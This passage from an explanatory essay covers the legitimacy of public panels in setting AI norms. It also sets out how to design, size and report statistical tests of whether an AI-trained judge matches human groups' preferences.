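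Working as an annotator does not by itself give anyone that authority. Coyne argues that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developers agree to be bound by its verdicts. A representative sample meets only the first condition if the company can set its verdicts aside.

He doesn't think the public should decide everything. He would let developers choose a chatbot's tone largely to suit themselves, because it is their product and their reputation. He thinks raters judging offensiveness should report what their community thinks. He would give authority over political controversies to a representative public, including whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the election question has a factual answer, but thinks the decision to refuse raises a separate issue of democratic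 legitimacy.

OpenAI kept the final say in its international study, so in Coyne's terms the participants provided evidence but did not exercise authority. The researchers turned disagreements between participants and the ranker into proposals for changing the Model Spec, and internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. The reviewers sometimes had good reason to look beyond the rankings. For example, someone comparing four answers to one political request can't easily see that a permissive rule might let a campaign produce manipulative messages on a huge scale.

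A developer that claims the public decided, while keeping control itself, appears to pass responsibility to the public for harm the public had no power to prevent. Coyne calls this a kind of "responsibility laundering". OpenAI was fairly open about the limits of its process, saying its heavy use of automation might not provide enough legitimacy and that it hadn't checked its final proposals with participants.

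Some writers would limit what even a properly authorised majority can decide. González Barman and colleagues would exclude racist and sexist values from raters' instructions. They propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point because many countries accept it, at least formally, but they admit that its interpretation is controversial. They would have a panel with varied perspectives write the instructions and monitor how raters apply them, but someone would first have to choose that panel.

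One prompt in Hitzig and colleagues' data came from a manager asking how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. On average, participants opposed helping him even within the law, so nobody needed to overrule them. Another panel might have favoured helping him. A developer who would reject that verdict should say so before the test, because discarding unwelcome verdicts afterwards makes it possible to obtain agreement from any panel.

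### What to do when the panel is split

Averaging makes sense when a question has a right answer and most disagreement is error. Coyne points out that when the question is what a community finds offensive, the spread of opinion is part of what raters should report. Majority voting can also settle a dispute that has no right answer, and people who lose one vote may accept the result if they expect to win others, but a group that nearly always loses has less reason to do so.

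OpenAI reports that every session run by one of the grant teams included a few people who felt strongly that it was wrong to restrict what AI assistants could answer, and majority votes produced results they strongly opposed.

Huang and colleagues used a rule that gives smaller groups more protection. They sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, then scored each proposed principle:

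group-aware consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

They accepted principles that scored at least about 0.72. A principle with unanimous support in one group therefore needed about 72% support in the other, and one with equal support in both needed about 85% in each.

This rule works less well when groups completely disagree. In the invented 80/20 pool, all of group A wants advice about quarrels between neighbours and all of group B wants the assistant to stay out. A principle favouring advice has 80% support overall but scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one favouring staying out also scores 0. Neither would enter the constitution, so the model would rely on whatever it had learned elsewhere.

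The score also depends on the number of groups. A principle with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups, but 0.66 if there are four. It would pass in the first case and fail in the second, even though people's opinions are the same.

Jury learning instead requires someone to decide openly whose votes count. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate new comments. The user specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and combines the predictions, then repeats this with other matching annotators.

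The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times their share in the original dataset, and using the juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

Jury learning makes clear whose views are counted, but it doesn't ensure that the selection is fair. When two groups disagree completely on a question, choosing the jurors effectively decides the verdict. The jurors are also a model's predictions, so testing an AI judge against them would compare one model with another, without asking anyone in the groups concerned about the new comments. Jury learning is therefore more useful for deciding how to combine real people's ratings than as a replacement for a panel.

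Researchers can also keep the disagreement in the data. Hitzig and colleagues published two versions of their criteria. The shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants. The full version averages about 15 criteria per prompt. Some of these contradict each other, so no answer could satisfy them all, and someone training a single model eventually has to choose between them. A convergence test doesn't require that choice, because researchers can report how often the judge agrees with each group.

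### Matching the panel to the claim

Testing the broad claim that an AI's norms match human norms requires more than one of these panels. Representative samples from several countries, questioned in their own languages, would provide much of the evidence. Researchers would also need to recruit extra participants from groups that a mistake could hurt and report each group's results separately. On questions with a factual component, experts should check the facts before anyone else rates the answers, because a preference for an answer with the wrong dose of medicine reflects a factual error rather than a norm.

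| Claim | Panel | What agreement would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can replace labels that a developer already buys | The original kind of crowdworker, rating fresh examples | Whether anyone else shares these workers' preferences |
| The judge hasn't just learned particular workers' habits | Held-out contractors | What people outside this line of work think |
| The adults of a named country share the judge's preferences | A nationally representative sample | The views of small groups and of other countries |
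| The judge's norms hold across several societies | Representative samples from each, in local languages | How much each country should count, and what people elsewhere think |
| A company's customers like the answers the judge likes | A random sample of actual users | Whether the answers are accurate or harm other people |
| The judge recognises harm to a group as its members see it | People from that group | How to weigh that harm against other people's interests |
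| The judge meets professional standards | Experts in the subject | Whether the public finds the answers acceptable |
| The judge's principles withstand ethical criticism | Ethicists with differing views, independent of the developer | Whether other ethicists, or the public, would accept them |
| The judge agrees with what people think on reflection | A representative sample that deliberates first | What the wider public thinks now, and how far the process shaped the result |
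| The public has authorised the norms | A random or representative panel whose decision the developer has agreed to accept | Whether the decision is right |

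## How to build and report a convergence test

Suppose a developer claims that an assistant trained on AI feedback reflects the norms of British adults as well as one trained on human feedback does. To test this, researchers could show pairs of responses to a panel of British adults and count how often each assistant's reward model gives the higher score to the response that a panel member prefers. They would then compare the two rates within each group of panel members.

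### Fixing the claim and the instructions

Researchers should write down the reference population, the groups, the measure and the pass mark before anyone labels anything. Otherwise they can find parity by choosing whichever population agrees with the AI. For example, they might divide British adults into four age bands, and each band into people with and without a degree, which makes eight groups that don't overlap.

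The people who label data for the human-trained model should come from the same population. If they were American crowdworkers, the AI-trained model could match the human-trained one while both served British adults badly.

The labellers, the AI judge and the panel should all get the same instruction. Otherwise, a difference between the models may only reflect a difference in wording, as may have happened in Constitutional AI. The instruction should also specify whether people should give their own view or predict someone else's. In *Whose Preferences?* (2024), annotators judged fairness for themselves and also predicted what the average American would say. Race and LGBTQ+ identity had significant effects on the predictions but not on the annotators' own opinions. Mixing the two kinds of answer in one panel would blur differences between groups or create false ones.

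### Choosing prompts and responses

The test should include both routine and contested items, with results reported separately, because high agreement on routine items can hide much lower agreement on contested ones. The responses should also differ in the values they express. Researchers can ask a model for a varied set, as Zhang and colleagues did, but they should check the result. In that study, an AI judge correctly identified which of two prepared responses better fitted a given value 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the value, so people should check at least the contested pairs. The prompts should be new, so that neither model has trained on them, and the order of the responses should be random.

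Several members of each group should label every pair so that researchers can estimate the group's agreement ceiling. Two models can be equally good and still fall well short of that ceiling, so researchers could also require each model to come within, say, 10 points of it.

### Recruiting the panel

In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, as when researchers write to randomly chosen addresses. An opt-in panel, made up of people who have signed up to take surveys, costs much less, and researchers can match it to the census. Zhang and colleagues' samples were representative by age, gender, education and region, and in the US also by race. Matching on those traits doesn't guarantee that people who join survey panels want the same things from a chatbot as people who don't.

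A probability sample has a similar weakness if many people ignore the invitation. Suppose 40% of those invited take part and the two models agree with them equally often, but the AI-trained model would have done 10 points worse among the 60% who don't reply. The true shortfall across everyone invited is then 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, but the test shows none, and inviting more people in the same way wouldn't help. Reminders, payment and a paper or telephone version might help. Researchers can also compare the panel's answers to a few standard questions, such as ones on religion or politics, with those from a high-quality national survey. I would choose a probability sample for a claim about a whole country, and an opt-in panel for trying out the items.

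When a panel spans several countries, translation can change what people are judging. A polite refusal in English may sound cold in Hindi, and a rater who marks it down may be objecting to the translator's wording. Zhang and colleagues used professional translators. Researchers can also check for this problem by having bilingual people label some pairs in both languages and seeing how often their choices change.

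Researchers also have to decide whether to translate responses or generate them in each language. Zhang and colleagues found that models leaned less towards secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some leaned the other way in Hindi. Translated responses work for testing whether people in different countries share a norm, but a claim about how the assistant treats Hindi speakers requires responses it wrote in Hindi.

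### Why "not significantly different" isn't "equal"

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume the models are equal and look for evidence against that assumption. A small study will often produce too little evidence to reject it, whether or not the models are equal. To support a claim of parity, researchers have to assume instead that the AI-trained model is worse by some amount that matters, called the margin, and find evidence against that.

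A non-inferiority test checks that the AI-trained model isn't worse by more than the margin. An equivalence test checks that it is neither worse nor better by more than the margin. With a 5% error rate on each side, researchers can run both tests by calculating

shortfall ± 1.645 × standard error

where the shortfall is the human-trained model's agreement minus the AI-trained model's. The AI-trained model is non-inferior if the upper end of this interval is below the margin, and equivalent if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The table shows three invented results with a 5-point margin and separate raters for each model.

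| Judgments per model | Human-trained | AI-trained | Interval for the shortfall | Significantly different? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 64% | −2 to 14 points | No | No | No |
| 10,000 | 70% | 68% | 1 to 3 points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 70% | 78% | −10 to −6 points | Yes | Yes | No |

Many readers would read the first result as showing parity, although the AI-trained model could be 14 points worse. The second result is statistically significant, but the difference is too small to matter by the researchers' own standard.

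Non-inferiority is the right test for the claim about British adults, because nobody would object if the AI-trained model agreed with them more often. An equivalence test suits a claim that the two kinds of feedback are interchangeable, but it needs more data. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, an AI exactly as accurate as the human annotators passed the equivalence test only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

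### Setting the margin

Researchers should choose the margin before seeing any results, and explain why they chose it. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares how well people and language models work out whether "they" is singular or plural. It uses a margin of two percentage points because smaller differences in accuracy would not matter in practice for that kind of annotation.

A test can also base its margin on how much people vary. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) takes two groups of human annotators, measures the agreement within each, and sets the margin at a fraction of the difference, such as half. This ties the margin to a difference that people already tolerate, but with small groups that difference depends heavily on luck. With a fraction of one half, alphas of 0.50 and 0.30 give a margin of 0.10, but if both groups happen to have an alpha of 0.50, the margin is zero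 and no model can pass.

Omar and colleagues set their margin at a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha) for a panel of three, so a group whose members disagree more gets a wider margin. That may be reasonable for testing whether an AI can replace an annotator, but it gives divided groups weaker protection. I think a fixed margin is better for comparing groups and easier to explain, since five points means one extra mismatch in every 20 judgments.

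### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose both models really agree with a group about 70% of the time, and different people judge for each model. The number of independent judgments needed for each model is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 1,040

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% error rate, and the 0.842 comes from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of passing if the models are equal. The 0.05 is the margin, which is squared in the formula, so a margin of 2 points would need about 6,490 judgments.

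Judgments by the same person aren't independent. Someone who dislikes long answers will dislike them all day, so their twentieth judgment is less informative than a first judgment from someone new. If each rater gives m judgments and the correlation between them is ρ, researchers have to multiply the number of judgments by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The test now needs about 2,020 judgments from about 101 raters, for each model and each group.

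Collecting more judgments from each rater reduces the number of raters the test needs, but never below 0.05 × 1,040 = 52 per model. About fifteen people did most of the labelling in Anthropic's select group, which is too few for a test like this.

Repeated labels on the same pair also carry overlapping information. If ten people label each pair and their labels have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect rises by 9 × 0.1 to 2.85, and the test needs about 2,960 judgments. Researchers can omit this adjustment only if they make no claim about pairs outside the test.

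### The cost of testing many groups

With 80% power in each of eight separate groups, two equal models have a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of passing in all of them. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 97% power in each group, which takes about 2,130 independent judgments per model instead of 1,040.

Researchers don't need to correct the error rate if they claim that the model passes in *every* group, because that claim fails if the model fails in any group. They do need to correct it if they want to name the groups in which the model passed, because each additional test adds another chance of passing by luck. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% error rate by eight, raises the number of judgments needed for 80% power in each group to about 1,870.

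Omar and colleagues ran their replacement test within 13 overlapping groups of DICES-350 raters, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four language models passed on the whole pool, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one of them also failed in two more groups. Omar and colleagues interpret these failures as misalignment that the pooled test averaged out. But all the failures were narrow, and failing a non-inferiority test doesn't prove that a model is worse. Even a model with a 95% chance of passing in each of 13 independent groups would fail in at least one about half the time.

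### Using the same judgments for both models

The cheapest way to save money is to use each rater's choice to score both models. When the models pick the same response, they are both right or both wrong about the rater, so the judgment adds nothing to the difference between them. Only pairs on which they pick differently matter. If q is the share of such pairs, the number of judgments is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × q / 0.05²

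If the models differ on 20% of pairs, this comes to about 495 judgments, and the same judgments are used for both models. Researchers can calculate q before hiring anyone by running both models on the items. The table includes the design effect of 1.95.

| Design | Raters per group | Raters for eight groups |
|---|---|---|
| Separate raters for each model, 80% power in each group | 202 | 1,620 |
| Separate raters, 80% chance of passing in all eight | 416 | 3,330 |
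| Same raters for both models, 80% power in each group | 48 | 390 |
| Same raters, 80% chance of passing in all eight | 99 | 790 |

Pairing isn't possible when, for example, raters hold live conversations with the assistants, because each conversation develops differently. A model can pass by differing from its rival on very few pairs only if the pairs tested include the contested ones.

### Small groups and multilevel models

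Some groups are so small that an ordinary sample won't include even 48 raters from them. Researchers can recruit extra members, perhaps through community organisations, and then give the group's raters less weight when calculating results for the whole population.

A multilevel model can also help by using information from similar groups. In a survey method called multilevel regression and poststratification, researchers model how answers vary with traits such as age and education, predict the average answer for each combination of traits, and weight the predictions by each combination's share of the population. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) describes this method as a common way to get stable estimates for groups with little or no data. The model can also use information from neighbouring categories to estimate each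 one. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) tried this for age groups in simulated surveys with 2,448 combinations of traits.

Suppose an AI-trained model agrees with a small group on 60% of 30 judgments and with similar groups 72% of the time, and that groups like these typically differ by about 5 points. In a simple multilevel model, the group's own data get a weight of

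30 / (30 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05²) = 0.26

and the estimate is 0.26 × 60 + 0.74 × 72, or about 69%. Its standard error is about 4 points instead of 8, as if the group had supplied 114 judgments instead of 30.

The saving in judgments depends on the group resembling its neighbours, which a convergence test is partly meant to check. If the model's true agreement with this group is 60%, a multilevel estimate based on few of the group's judgments hides most of the problem. With 600 judgments, the estimate would be about 61%, because the group's own data would dominate. Researchers should publish the raw figure beside the modelled one, and shouldn't declare a pass for a group whose result comes mostly from other groups' data.

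### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who want to know whether an AI judge could stand in for a member of the panel can use the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed for a small group of annotators who label the same items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, check whether the AI or the absent annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
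3. Calculate the share of items on which the AI did at least as well, and the share on which the annotator did.
4. Test whether the AI's share is higher than the annotator's share minus a margin.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. They suggest margins of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. These wide margins help explain why so few items are enough. In the earlier calculation for separate raters, a 10-point margin would have required only about 260 judgments per model, and a 20-point margin about 65.

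On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six language models passed. None passed on MT-Bench, where people choose the better of two chatbot conversations, which is the task most like preference labelling. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well pass.

The test assumes that the annotators' combined judgment approximates a right answer, which is why Calderon and colleagues recommend experts where possible and warn that someone could get an AI to pass by comparing it with careless annotators. It also assumes that a person who disagrees with the rest is wrong. For example, ten annotators might come from the invented 80/20 pool, and the judge might always give group A's answer about quarrels between neighbours. When a member of B is left out, the judge agrees with eight of the remaining nine people and the absent member agrees with one, so the judge wins easily. When a member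 of A is left out, the two tie. Under the test, the judge beats all ten annotators even though it never agrees with B.

Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to minority annotators, or to items that a single annotator flagged. Running the test separately within each group is simpler and avoids deciding how much extra a minority view should count. Each annotator should still label at least 30 items. Omar and colleagues' version doesn't need the same people to label everything, so it suits a large panel better.

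The margins are also larger for experts, partly because experts cost more and replacing them with an AI saves more money. Saving money is a good reason to accept slightly worse labels, but it is irrelevant to whether an AI shares anyone's norms. A convergence test needs a margin based on how much disagreement would matter to the people concerned.

### Simulating the missing groups

Researchers may be tempted to have a language model answer for a group that is hard to recruit. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) makes a fairly strong case that this can work for opinion polls. Its method estimates the distribution of a population's answers by modelling differences between and within demographic groups, without training on opinion data. Across four language models, its error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of an earlier method.

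But the improvement is over another simulation, so it doesn't show that the remaining error is small enough for a test with a 5-point margin. The test questions all come from one collection of surveys, and according to the paper, the method doesn't recover exactly how common particular combinations of traits are. Poll answers are also only indirect evidence of which of two replies a group would prefer.

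Simulated raters have done badly on tasks closer to preference labelling. Occhipinti and colleagues found that naming a demographic group often moved the judges they tested further from the group's real ratings. Training on real people's labels helps only somewhat. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, adding demographic information reduced the average error from 0.87 to 0.77 points when predicting one person's rating.

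The more basic objection, which also applies to jury learning, is that the test would only compare one model with another. If the simulator and the AI-trained model learned from much the same text, they may make the same errors in predicting what older people without degrees want, and the test will count those errors as agreement.

AI labels can still make real people's labels go further. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) considers how to estimate each group's average rating from both kinds, given that rare groups tend to get few human labels and that AI labels may be biased for some groups. One standard correction is

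group average = AI's average over all items + average of (human − AI) over items that people also labelled

If the AI's offensiveness ratings average 2.0 over 5,000 comments, and members of the group rate a random 300 of those comments 0.4 higher on average than the AI does, the corrected average is 2.4. Without human ratings from the group, researchers can't correct the AI's average, so they should say that the group is missing and leave it out of the claim.

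### What to report

A reader should be able to find the following in the published test:

- the claim, the reference population and the groups, with the date on which researchers fixed them
- how they recruited the panel, how many people they invited, how many took part and whom they removed
- the number of raters and judgments in each group, and each group's relevant traits
- the full instructions to the labellers, the AI judge and the panel, in every language
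- where the prompts and responses came from, which items were contested, and how often the two models picked differently
- the margin, the reason for it, and the planned error rate and power
- each group's agreement ceiling and both models' agreement with the group, with intervals, for routine and contested items separately
- any weighting, multilevel modelling or AI-generated labels, with the raw results alongside
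- the groups in which the model failed, and those too small to test
- the individual labels, with raters' traits where this doesn't risk identifying anyone
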